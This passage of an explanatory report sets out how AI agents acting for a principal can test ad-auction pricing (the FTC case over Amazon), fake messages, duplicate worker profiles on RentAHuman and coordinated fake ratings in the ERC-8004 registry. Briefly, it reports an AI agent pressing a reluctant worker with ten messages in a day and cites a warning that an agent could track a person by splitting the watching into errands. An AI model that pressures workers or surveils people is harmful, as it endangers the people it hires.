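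Amazon also denies that anyone was harmed. It says the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024, while the share of clicks that led to a sale rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025. In 2024, about 92% of winning ads did not have the highest bid, and the average winner's bid was about the 128th highest. Amazon estimates that advertisers would have paid over $8 billion more between 2021 and 2025 if it had ranked ads by bid alone. It expects its method to bring advertisers at least 58% more sales in 2026 than ranking by bid alone would, and at least a 46% better return on their spending. It says the FTC has no evidence that shoppers paid higher prices.

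On the charge of deception, Amazon says the FTC reviewed about 1.5 million pages but relies on a few simplified explanations and emails in which staff were trying out ideas. Three training courses with the older description had 1,849 enrolments, and 928 people watched one of the videos. Amazon says it removed or corrected such material when it found it, and that its help pages now explain reserves. It also argues that advertisers respond to what they pay and sell, whatever the description says. Eighty per cent of bid changes came within a day of an earlier change. When one advertiser stopped bidding on certain keywords, its competitors' average bids on those keywords fell from $15.96 to $2.74.

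PPC Land notes that to reach the $8 billion estimate, Amazon compares its auction with a hypothetical one that ranks advertisers purely by bid, while the FTC compares each charge with the second price the same auction had already produced. The estimate therefore doesn't address the FTC's complaint, because advertisers could have gained from better ranking and still paid more than the advertised rule allowed.

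Amazon's figures also show that average winning bids fell by half between 2019 and 2024, which makes the flat cost per click less reassuring. If both averages cover the same clicks, winners paid at least twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019. That fits the FTC's account of how prices changed, though it doesn't show that Amazon misled anyone.

Frequent bid changes show that advertisers react to results, but they may not react enough. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, found that when a platform switched from second-price to first-price auctions, bidders lowered their bids, but by less than was justified given the competition they faced.

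The court has not yet decided whether the FTC's allegations are true. Nordqvist (2026), in *Ad auction averages can hide how prices are set, research shows*, described the case as pending in late October. On 5 November, Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs had filed a less redacted version of the complaint. According to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*, the new details include an allegation that Amazon raised prices by as much as 250% to bring in an extra $87 million.

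### Why one auction proves nothing

Suppose an advertiser bids $10 and its only real rival bids $6. Under the advertised rule, the winner should pay $6, but the platform charges $10. The winner sees only its own bid and the charge, which would be the same if another advertiser had also bid $10. A charge of $7, $8 or $9 could likewise match another advertiser's bid. The rival doesn't know what the winner paid or whether a third advertiser bid more than $6. The platform can therefore charge anything above $6, up to $10, and neither bidder can prove the overcharge.

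Gans builds on a 2020 result by Akbarpour and Li, who call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking its own rules in ways that no bidder could detect. A second-price auction fails this test. But in a first-price auction, the winner can check the charge immediately, because it should equal the winner's own bid.

PPC Land notes that William Vickrey, the economist who analysed second-price auctions in 1961, recommended showing the winner the second-best bid. Amazon shows advertisers neither that bid nor the charge for each click. Showing the bid would not be enough, because a platform that can invent a price can also invent a bid. To verify the price, an agent would need either the runner-up's signed bid or an independent auditor with access to the records.

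### What an advertiser learns from thousands of auctions

An advertiser might learn from the thousands of auctions in a campaign what it couldn't learn from one. Gans shows that this depends on what the platform reports, and compares two kinds of report. One marks every win for which the charge equalled the bid, and the other gives only how often the advertiser won and what it paid on average.

An agent can detect a soft reserve quickly by looking for charges equal to its own bid. In Gans's model, rival bids can take any value, so an exact tie practically never happens and the first such charge disproves the second-price description. Real bids come in whole cents and sometimes tie, so an agent should consider how often the charge equals its bid. Suppose ties would account for 4% of wins in an honest auction, while a soft reserve makes the charge equal the bid in 80% of wins. Each such charge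 is 20 times as likely under the soft reserve. An agent that starts with 99 to 1 odds against a soft reserve would put its probability at 80% after two wins in which the charge equaled its bid. This assumes that the two charges are independent, which they wouldn't be if the agent and a rival both bid exactly $10 all day. An odd bid such as $9.87 makes that coincidence less likely.

An advertiser that sees only averages may never detect the same soft reserve. Suppose a click is worth $10 to the advertiser, every win brings a click, and the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $20. An advertiser that bids $10 wins 500 of 1,000 auctions. At genuine second prices, it would pay $5 on average. If the platform charges the full bid in 80% of wins, chosen at random, the average is $9. An advertiser that believes the auction is second-price, as described, will conclude that the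 best rival bids it beat averaged about $9. Nothing in the report contradicts this, because a genuine second-price auction could produce the same win rate and average price.

The advertiser also has no reason to experiment. Bidding its full value is best under the rule it believes in, so it bids $10 again, and the next report fits its belief just as well. Gans proves that such an advertiser never learns, however long the campaign lasts.

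A little doubt doesn't help an advertiser much. Gans considers one that gives some probability to a soft reserve but sets each bid to maximise its expected profit in the current auction. In the example, a 1% suspicion lowers the best bid from $10 to $9.92, a 10% suspicion lowers it to $9.26, and certainty lowers it to $5.56. The advertiser learns little about whether the reserve is soft from such small cuts. Gans finds that the minimum number of auctions it needs before it considers a soft reserve more likely than not is inversely proportional to its initial doubt, so with a tenth of the doubt, the minimum is ten times as large.

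With marked charges, the advertiser's total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, no matter how trusting it was at first or how long it bids. But the expected loss grows without limit with averages if rivals sometimes bid more than the advertisement is worth to the advertiser, even though the advertiser is certain to learn the truth eventually.

Amazon argues that advertisers adjust to results. In Gans's model, this argument holds if reports mark each charge that equals the bid. It fails if advertisers see only averages, trust the description of the auction and bid their full value. The FTC alleges that Amazon's reports showed only averages. PPC Land describes invoices that did not list individual clicks, and keyword reports that combined desktop and mobile results. An internal plan from 2019 called this "highly obfuscated reporting".

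If every advertiser knew about a soft reserve, the platform might earn no extra revenue from it. *Soft Floors in Auctions* shows that when bidders' values follow the same distribution, they lower their bids enough to cancel the effect on revenue. Any extra revenue then comes from advertisers who haven't adjusted their bids. When only some have adjusted, the winner may also not be the advertiser who values the position most.

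### How a bidding agent can test the price

An agent should start with the platform's current terms. According to PPC Land, Amazon has stated on a support page since March 2026 that the price may exceed the runner-up's bid but never the advertiser's maximum. The agent should therefore treat its bid as a price it may have to pay, even if an older training page gives the price as one cent above the runner-up's bid. In the example, bidding the full $10 under the soft reserve earns $500 over 1,000 auctions, and bidding $5.56 earns $1,389. If the agent wrongly suspects a soft reserve and makes the same cut in a genuine second-price auction, its profit falls from $2,500 to $2,006.

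The agent should also log each charge beside the bid that produced it, with the time, keyword and position. This is impossible if the platform's own software changes the bid before the auction. Amazon's automatic strategies can raise some bids by up to 900%, which turns $1 into $10, so the agent should switch them off during a test. An Amazon service supplies hourly figures by keyword and placement. If a keyword gets one click in an hour, the hourly average is the price of that click.

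If only averages are available, the agent can alternate between two bids and work out what the extra wins cost. Gans identifies such incremental costs as evidence that can tell the two pricing rules apart. In the example, the figures for 1,000 auctions at each bid would be:

| | Wins | Total cost with second prices | Total cost with the soft reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid of $10 | 500 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
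| Bid of $8 | 400 | $1,600 | $2,880 |
| Difference | 100 | $900 | $1,620 |

At second prices, the extra 100 wins cost $9 each. They can't cost more than $10 each, because the best rival bid in those auctions was between $8 and $10. With the soft reserve they cost $16.20 each, because the higher bid also raises the price of the 400 auctions the agent would have won anyway.

Testing with a bid of $8 instead of $10 lowers the profit over 1,000 auctions by $100 if the auction is honest and raises it by $620 if the soft reserve exists. An agent that thinks a soft reserve is at least 14% likely should therefore expect to gain from the lower bid, even before it uses what it learns. A less suspicious agent may still find the test worthwhile if it has a long campaign ahead. Gans's slow learner never runs the test because it considers only the current auction.

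The test can give a false alarm when the platform sells several positions. Suppose a low bid wins the second position and gets 80 clicks at $2 each, while a higher bid wins the first position and gets 100 clicks at $6 each. The extra 20 clicks cost $440, or $22 each, even though there is no soft reserve. The agent therefore has to compare results within a single position.

Competition must also be the same for both bids, so the agent should choose between them at random within the same hours rather than compare one week with the next. This matters most around holidays. The FTC alleges that Amazon raised its surcharges around big shopping days partly because rising real demand made them hard to detect.

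According to PPC Land, Amazon's auction team effectively removed a limit on surcharges on 10 December 2021, and prices jumped. Within days, more than twenty agencies and advertisers began to complain, and some noted that prices for brand names looked close to those in a first-price auction. Amazon told them that holiday shopping behaviour was responsible. Three years later, the team planned to raise reserves more slowly to avoid another obvious spike, according to Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*. An agent that looks only for sudden jumps would miss a gradual rise, so agents should repeat the two-bid test from time to time.

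Finally, the agent should ask the platform for a record of each auction, or at least to flag every charge that equals the agent's bid. Such a flag reveals no rival's bid, so the platform can't cite other advertisers' confidentiality as a reason to refuse. The request may still fail. In late 2024 a manufacturer asked Amazon how it set prices and, after six weeks of legal review, learned only that the cost would never exceed its maximum bid. A refusal doesn't prove that the platform uses a soft reserve, but the agent must then rely on its own tests.

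### Google's altered runner-up

A platform can also change the price by altering a real competitor's position. *Randomizing in Search Ad Auctions to Extract Revenue from Runaway Winners* (Van Tartwijk, 2026) describes a change Google made to its search advertising auctions in 2019. When the two best scores were close, Google raised the runner-up's score, so that the runner-up looked like a higher bidder and sometimes won. Google defined "close" so broadly that in some cases the leader had to bid 3.7 times as much as the runner-up to be safe from losing this way.

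In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist. He cited this mechanism, among other ways of adjusting prices, as direct evidence of monopoly power, but he made no finding of deception. Google's economic expert had defended the mechanism as a way to show users a wider variety of advertisements.

The runner-up in Google's auction was a genuine advertiser, so a bidding agent would have learned nothing about the price by checking its identity. The agent would also learn less by varying its bids than in the Amazon example. Van Tartwijk finds that the random element prevents advertisers from working out separately what their rivals are willing to pay and how the platform sets the price.

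### Messages that sell subscriptions

The FTC has also accused platforms of using fake participants to sell subscriptions. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office took action against NGL Labs, whose app lets people receive anonymous messages. They alleged that NGL sent users fake messages that appeared to come from real people, then sold them a subscription that supposedly revealed the senders. NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to under-18s. In September 2025, the FTC made similar allegations about fake messages against the company behind Sendit, another anonymous messaging app.

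The FTC's 2019 case against Match Group, which owns the dating site Match.com, involved accounts that outsiders had created. The FTC alleged that Match emailed non-paying users to say that someone was interested in them, even when it had already flagged that person's account as probably fraudulent. Users had to subscribe to read the person's message. Between mid-2016 and mid-2018, nearly 500,000 people allegedly subscribed within a day of such an email. A judge dismissed the claims about these messages in 2022. Match paid $14 million in 2025 to settle the remaining claims, which concerned matters such as its guarantee and cancellation practices.

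In all three cases, an agent that manages a principal's account would see a similar notice that somebody has written, and a charge to find out more. The notice is weak evidence of a genuine counterparty because the platform profits from it whether or not the sender is real. With an anonymous messaging app, the agent can open a second inbox and share its address with nobody. Any message that arrives there probably comes from the platform. On a dating or hiring site, the agent can refuse to pay until the other party has answered a question that requires reading the principal's profile. Even a good answer may come from a fraudster, so any first payment should be small.

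## RentAHuman, a market where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for jobs that software can't do by itself, such as collecting a parcel or checking that a shop exists. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. An agent hiring there needs someone who is human, will do the work and doesn't also run the other profiles the agent is comparing. RentAHuman benefits from appearing active, and one investigation found that most of its profiles were duplicates.

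### From task to payment

A worker's profile lists skills, a location and an hourly rate. It can also show a verification badge and a cryptocurrency wallet address (Mehta and Deshkumar, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026).

According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the requester describes the task, the place and the proof it wants, then chooses among the people who apply. The worker does the job and sends the proof. The requester checks it and releases the payment from escrow.

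The requester can be a person using the website or an AI agent connected to it. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the site's software interface, an agent can search for workers, post tasks, message applicants, make bookings and fund the escrow by card or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.

The site holds the money, but the requester decides whether the work is good enough. An agent therefore risks little if a worker does nothing, but a worker who does the whole job may go unpaid if the requester never approves it.

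### How many workers there are

In December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Most of that total dates from the site's first weeks. Wilkins, in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work*, reported a rise from 73,000 users to 377,000 in less than a week, and the site claimed 539,000 by 20 February. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives 776,000 for July, so the total grew by only about 11,000 over the next five months. All these figures come from the company. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, put the number of visible profiles at 83 around the launch, when the site claimed more than 70,000 people.

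Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post of 15 March, summarises Eva Wolfangel's investigation of the site for the German newspaper Die Zeit in early 2026. Christopher Helm, a researcher in business informatics, had discovered that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded 500,000 profiles in February, and more than 400,000 of them were duplicates. Two-thirds of the rest had no details filled in, so an agent could have chosen between at most about 33,000. Every profile showed zero total bookings. The founders did not answer Die Zeit's questions.

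Artificial Studio sells AI tools and advertises them at the end of the post, and its conclusions go further than these findings. It calls the duplicates fake, but they could also come from a faulty sign-up form or from people who register twice. It also calls the whole site a scheme to resell a valuable web address, because Liteplo had written of "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". That may have been a joke, and the site was still running in December. Whatever their cause, the duplicates make the number of profiles a poor guide to the number of people. RentAHuman's published totals kept rising afterwards, so there is no sign that it removed 400,000 duplicates.

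Some people may have earned money through RentAHuman despite the zero bookings in February. Gizmodo found one person who said they had done a task and been paid. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. Helm's column may also have counted only direct bookings, which the site's software interface handles separately from posted tasks. *RentAHuman*, the company's page on the website of start-up investor Y Combinator, lists in-store photos and an AI-managed laundromat among the company's projects but gives no numbers. In October, Pérez Colomé's *Hire a human* (2026) still called the company's success symbolic.

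An agent's base rate should be the share of fakes among applicants, but nobody has published an estimate of that. The agent can't use any of these totals instead. Perhaps four profiles in five are duplicates, but abandoned duplicates don't apply for jobs.

The verification badge doesn't help much. Artificial Studio reports that some workers paid $10 a month for verification, on the promise that agents would see their profiles more often. The fee may deter someone from verifying a hundred profiles, which would cost $1,000 a month, but not from verifying two for $20. It also takes a large share of an honest worker's earnings, since the median task in Mehta and Deshkumar's data paid $25.

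### "Completed" tasks with nobody hired

Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February 2026. One task can ask for hundreds of workers, and the 303 tasks together offered 12,049 places. The site's home page showed the same number as its total of "bounties", its word for tasks. Press reports of 11,000 job ads that month therefore probably counted places, and the true number of ads was in the hundreds.

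| Status on 20 February | Share of tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 55% | 168 |
| Cancelled | 17% | 50 |
| Assigned to a worker | 13% | 39 |
| Marked "completed" | 12% | 37 |
| Some places filled | 3% | 9 |

Very few of the places had been filled, though the study gives inconsistent figures. Its text implies 295, or 2.4%, while a table lists a fill rate of 0.8%. It also gives two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000. Whichever figures are right, there were at least 100 applications for every filled place.

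Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 had no places filled. Mehta and Deshkumar infer that some requesters get what they want while people are still applying, then close the task without hiring or paying anyone. They call this "engage-then-ghost". One of them tested this by applying for a task that involved following an Instagram page. He or she followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application and paid nothing.

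That single test shows that a requester can do this, but it doesn't show that 35 requesters did. The explanation is plausible for social-media tasks, where an eager applicant can do the job before being accepted, but less so for deliveries, because the worker first has to receive the parcel. A requester might also mark a task as completed because it no longer needs the work or has paid someone outside the site.

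Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, also earned nothing when he looked for work there. Ars Technica ran his account, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, no agent approached Rogers even at $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. One offered $10 for tweeting about a podcast, and he never heard back. An agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. For a third job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a taxi to a meeting point that changed on the way, then learned that the flyers weren't ready.

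Gizmodo found that another task, which asked people to hold up a sign, was really a contest in which everyone had to do the work and send in photos, but only the best three would be paid.

An honest agent has to hire from the same pool of disappointed workers. A request for payment before starting work is weaker evidence of fraud on this site than elsewhere, because honest workers here also have good reason to make it.

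### Which requesters are agents

Workers may want to know whether an AI agent or a person is hiring them, but the site's labels are unreliable. In February, 99 of the 303 tasks came through channels built for software, and the site labelled all of those requesters "human". One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". That speed suggests automation, although a person can use the software channels too.

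The site's best-known agent may have been a person. Several people had said publicly that a bot called Memeothy hired them through RentAHuman. According to Artificial Studio, three of them told Wolfangel they had contacted the bot themselves and made their deals in private messages on X. When Wolfangel wrote to Memeothy through the site, Memeothy took more than a week to reply and suggested moving to X. Mehta and Deshkumar found 18 tasks that moved contact or payment off the site, and judged all of them abusive. An honest agent should therefore keep its conversations and payments on the site, where they also leave a record.

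By the end of May, some requesters did have agent labels. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), an MIT study, examined 779 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 had a human label and 72 had an agent or bot label. The 72 came from 20 displayed names, and half came from a single name that also appeared on listings with a human label. Repeated checks on the worker were more common under agent labels, at 39% against 17%, but without that name the figures were 8% and 17%.

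Physical work was also more common in agent-labelled listings (75%) than in human-labelled ones (45%). But human-labelled listings were so much more numerous that only about 15% of labelled listings with physical work had the agent label, so a worker can't infer from physical work that an agent posted the listing. The labels come from users or the site, and YeckehZaare cautions that they can't show who designed or supervised a task. If workers are to know they are dealing with an agent, the agent should tell them so and name its principal.

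### What requesters demand as proof

YeckehZaare's main subject was the evidence that requesters ask for. Two people coded each listing independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

| The listing asks for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Photo | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of an outside account, such as social media | 24.4% |
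| Repeated checks | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

YeckehZaare also rated each listing from 0 to 5 for how much it exposes a worker, and 56% scored 4 or 5. The scale is the study's own, and no workers have tested it. More than half of the listings had already been cancelled, and the study didn't observe what workers sent.

Requesters asked for proof of identity almost three times as often as proof of location, although nearly half of the listings involved doing something in the physical world. For many errands that is the wrong priority, because the requester mainly needs to know that somebody went to the right place, which a passport doesn't show.

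### Hiring someone to photograph a storefront

Suppose a principal wants to order $2,000 of furniture from an online shop that gives a street address in another city. The principal's agent offers $20 on RentAHuman for a photo of the storefront. Escrow protects the $20, but the agent could lose the $2,000 if it believes a false photo. The agent should therefore base how carefully it checks on the size of the order, not on the price of the task.

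An applicant could send a picture from the web or an AI-generated one without visiting the shop. An applicant could also work for the shop. Even a real photo may mislead, because a fraudster can copy a genuine furniture shop's address. The task should therefore include going inside and asking the staff whether the website is theirs.

After choosing a worker, the agent sends a random code word for the worker to write on paper and hold up in front of the shop. An unedited photo showing that word must have been taken after the agent sent it. But image software can add a word to an old photo in seconds, so a live video is better. The agent can ask the worker to move the camera from the sign to the building next door, then zoom in on the opening hours. The worker shouldn't know these requests in advance, and the agent should trust the video less if the worker takes a long time to respond. A video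 can reveal the worker's voice and face, and the appointment tells a stranger where the worker will be. The agent can limit these risks by letting the worker pick the time, turning off the sound and asking only for views of the building.

An agent can ask a worker for a location record as evidence that they went to the job site. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, an account called "Claude" asked for photos of a glacier with the GPS coordinates stored in the image file. Anyone can change such coordinates with free software. A live position sent from a phone is harder to fake, but it shows only where the phone was, not who held it or what they photographed. Sharing a location for ten minutes at the job site reveals little that the agent doesn't already know from the job, but sharing it for a whole day can reveal where the worker lives.

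**Staged payment.** The agent could pay $5 when the video starts and $15 after checking it. If the escrow system can't split a payment, the agent can post two small tasks instead. This limits what each side can lose and gives an honest worker a reason to believe that the requester pays. It requires no personal information beyond what the worker already needs to get paid. However, it proves nothing about the photo, and a dishonest worker could take the $5 and leave.

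Even that requirement excludes some genuine people. The lawyer who wrote JURIST's commentary signed up from Iran and received a reply that the site's paid tasks were not available there. A genuine person turned away by such a filter is a false alarm that the agent never sees.

### One photographer or two

The agent might hire two workers for extra safety. Suppose one applicant in ten would send a fabricated photo. The chance that both photos are fabricated is 1% if the workers are independent, but still 10% if one person runs both accounts, in which case the second $20 adds no protection. An agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that one person runs both accounts should put the risk at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%, and higher if people with several accounts cheat more often.

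If the visits happen at different times, code words and location records don't show whether two people made them, because the same person can go in the morning under one account's name and in the afternoon under the other's. Douceur's condition for testing identities in computer networks, that the tests must run at the same moment, applies here too. The agent could ask for two simultaneous live videos, one from the shop and one from the nearest station, and then have the workers swap places. This would show that there are two people, but the owner of both accounts could still have sent a friend or hired a stand-in.

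A real identity document doesn't prove that its owner is doing the work, because people can borrow or buy documents. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts on Outlier, a platform that pays people to help train AI models. An account seller called Felix began to open an account with the phone number of "Bartolome", a person the investigators had invented. The investigators stopped when Outlier asked for Bartolome's photo ID. Felix said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work.

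Some tasks on RentAHuman could help people misrepresent who they are. Mehta and Deshkumar found tasks paying $12 to $15 for new email and phone accounts, with up to 100 places, and one paying $60 an hour to pose as someone else in job interviews.

| Proof | Does a person exist? | Was the work done? | Are two applicants different people? | What an honest worker gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo with a code word | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence | Handwriting |
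| Live video with surprise requests | Good evidence | Good evidence | Good evidence if both film at once in different places | Possibly face and voice; presence at a known time |
| Coordinates in the photo file | No evidence | Weak evidence | No evidence | Exact position |
| Live location from a phone | Weak evidence | Shows only that a phone was there | Weak evidence, even at the same moment | Movements while sharing is on |
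| Staged payment | No evidence | No evidence, but limits the loss | No evidence, unless the site checks for shared bank accounts | Nothing extra |
| Identity document | Shows that its owner exists | No evidence | Weak evidence, as people lend and sell documents | Name, birth date and face, with a risk of identity theft |

For the furniture order, the agent should hire one worker, pay in two stages and ask for a live video that includes the visit inside. It doesn't need to see the worker's passport. If a job requires an identity check, the site should do the check and tell the agent only the result. A personhood credential, which shows that someone is a distinct person without naming them, could reveal even less.

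The agent should also tell applicants why it wants the photo. JURIST warns that an agent could track somebody by splitting the work into harmless-looking errands, such as photographing an address or noting which car is parked outside, and giving each to a different worker. An applicant who asks what the photo is for may just be careful, so the agent shouldn't count the question against them.

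## The ERC-8004 agent registry and its coordinated reviewers

An agent that needs a document translated or a data set checked can hire another agent, often one whose owner its principal has never heard of. ERC-8004 is a technical standard for looking up such agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and choose one another "without pre-existing trust", for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

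The standard relies on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so anyone can read it and no single company can rewrite it. People write to it from an address, which works like an account number with a secret key. Creating an address is free and requires no name. Each entry carries a small fee in the blockchain's own currency, so a new address needs some of that currency before it can write anything.

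ERC-8004 defines three public registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. A rating is a number, with optional tags such as "quality" and an optional link to a file with details, such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry lets an agent ask an independent validator to check its work, for example by doing the job again. The validator answers with a score from 0 to 100.

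An agent should therefore be able to learn where to reach a stranger, how earlier clients rated it and whether anyone has checked its work. In practice, agents have had to rely on those ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any blockchain's main network by mid-May 2026.

The rules on who may leave a rating have loosened. In the first draft, an agent authorised a client to rate it by accepting the client's job, and a later draft on Ethereum's website required the agent's signature. The version now in use requires no authorisation. The rating function in Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, a software library for the standard, has no field for one, and the registry blocks ratings only from the agent's owner and operators. The old rule wouldn't have prevented fake praise, because a dishonest agent could authorise its own accounts. It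 kept out strangers who wanted to ruin an agent's score, but it also let the agent decide who could complain.

### Mostly empty entries

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026 on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
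| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Of 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000 had both a valid file and a declared service, and even a declared service may not work. ASPERN's *Rating changes*, a page of running counts from an analytics site, records a test on 30 November in which 279 of 2,088 agent hosts responded successfully.

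An empty entry isn't necessarily dishonest. Somebody may be reserving a name, and some platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses. Other entries look mass-produced, such as the 49,187 agents, almost all on BSC, that share one description of a trading agent. A buyer's agent can rule out most empty entries with little effort by opening the file and contacting the service. It should ignore the total number of registrations, which ASPERN put at 2.36 million in early December.

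### What a rating costs

Most agents in the registry have no ratings to judge. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that 95% of agents on Ethereum had none by 9 June.

Where ratings exist, their meaning is often unclear because the standard doesn't fix a scale. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some people rated from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. On Base, 730 of the numbers above 100 are revenue figures. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 100 for agent 9382, tagged "privacy". The comment with it praises audited implementations of ERC-8004 and doesn't mention the agent. Four minutes later the agent got another 100, also shown by QuickNode, with a comment on how the standard helps group decision-making.

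The registry also accepts ratings far outside the range from 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Ignoring out-of-range ratings doesn't solve the problem, because most agents have so few ratings that one more can decide the average. Xiong and colleagues calculated the cost of moving an agent's average past 90, which they treat as the threshold for trust. For the median agent it takes one rating, at a fee of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the fee. An attacker wouldn't necessarily gain that much, but even a much smaller gain would cover the fee.

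This attack works only against someone who averages everybody's ratings. The standard warns against doing so, and its summary function requires the caller to list which reviewers to include. A buyer's agent that already knows some reliable reviewers can list only them and exclude everyone else, but most agents won't know any.

Reviewers also don't have to buy anything. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because some reviewers might have paid without including proof, Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever paid anyone through x402, a system for automatic payments between programs. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The rest could have paid by other means or from another address. Some may not have needed to buy anything, since many tags on Base concern risk, which a monitoring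 service can assess from public records.

### Following the money to a shared funder

The ban on rating one's own agent applies to addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening a new one. The new address still needs money for fees, and the ledger permanently records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues used these records to group reviewers:

1. They identified the first address that sent each reviewer the blockchain's currency.
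2. They followed these links back. If A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, then B and C belong to one group.
3. They joined groups across the three blockchains. If A first funded B on Ethereum and C on Base, B and C also belong together.
4. They disregarded first funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), treating them as shared infrastructure.

The method flags reviewers as coordinated if they share a funder, regardless of what they wrote, when they wrote it or which agents they rated.

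| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flagged ratings didn't always raise scores. Among agents that kept some ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BSC. On Base the median barely changed, and the flagged reviewers had rated almost everything, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no file. A seller gains little from praise for an empty entry, so much of the activity on Base was probably automated bulk rating rather than self-promotion, though neither kind of rating is useful to a buyer.

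### Innocent reasons for a shared funder

If a thousand people buy their first currency from the same exchange, and the exchange sends it from one address, the rule above puts all thousand in one group. Xiong and colleagues describe an exception for smart contracts but none for exchanges, which usually pay out from ordinary addresses. Tracing the money further back makes this worse, because most of it eventually leads to an exchange. A platform that gives new users a few cents for fees, or an employer that funds its staff's accounts, would create the same pattern.

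Monitoring services are another possible source of false alarms. According to RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026), Davide Crapis, who co-wrote the standard, expects independent "watchtowers" to deal with fake reviews. A watchtower that rated thousands of agents from several of its own addresses would look just like a coordinated campaign, and its ratings would be coordinated, but they might also be accurate. Sentinel8004's *ERC-8004 on Celo Mainnet* describes a small project that does similar work, scoring all 2,902 agents on another blockchain, Celo, and writing the scores into the registry.

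After grouping the reviewers, Xiong and colleagues described how one group behaved on each blockchain. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder gave three agents 90 ratings, and 89% of these were exactly 100. On BSC, twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings there, and posted 6,295 of them within 24 hours. Independent customers are very unlikely to behave like this.

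The case from Base is the most convincing. One operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. The headline rule would have missed this case, and the researchers found the operator only by looking up who had triggered the payments.

These cases make coordination very likely in some large groups. They don't show how many of the other flagged reviewers were innocent, because nobody knows their true owners. Herzog could estimate false accusations on ricardo.ch by comparing a shill score with leaked contact details, but the registry has no such record. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for limiting what buyers can lose, therefore calls the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns".

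Ratings that cite payments partly test the method, and the result casts some doubt on it. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and the rule flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings that cited no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that citing a payment means nothing, because anyone can fill in that field. But they report that 669 of these ratings cited real payments, nearly all made through one escrow service. Only 57 of the 770 were not flagged, so at least 612 flagged ratings cited a real payment. The reviewers may have copied other people's payment numbers, or one owner may have been paying itself. They may also have been real customers who happened to share a funder, in which case the flags were false alarms.

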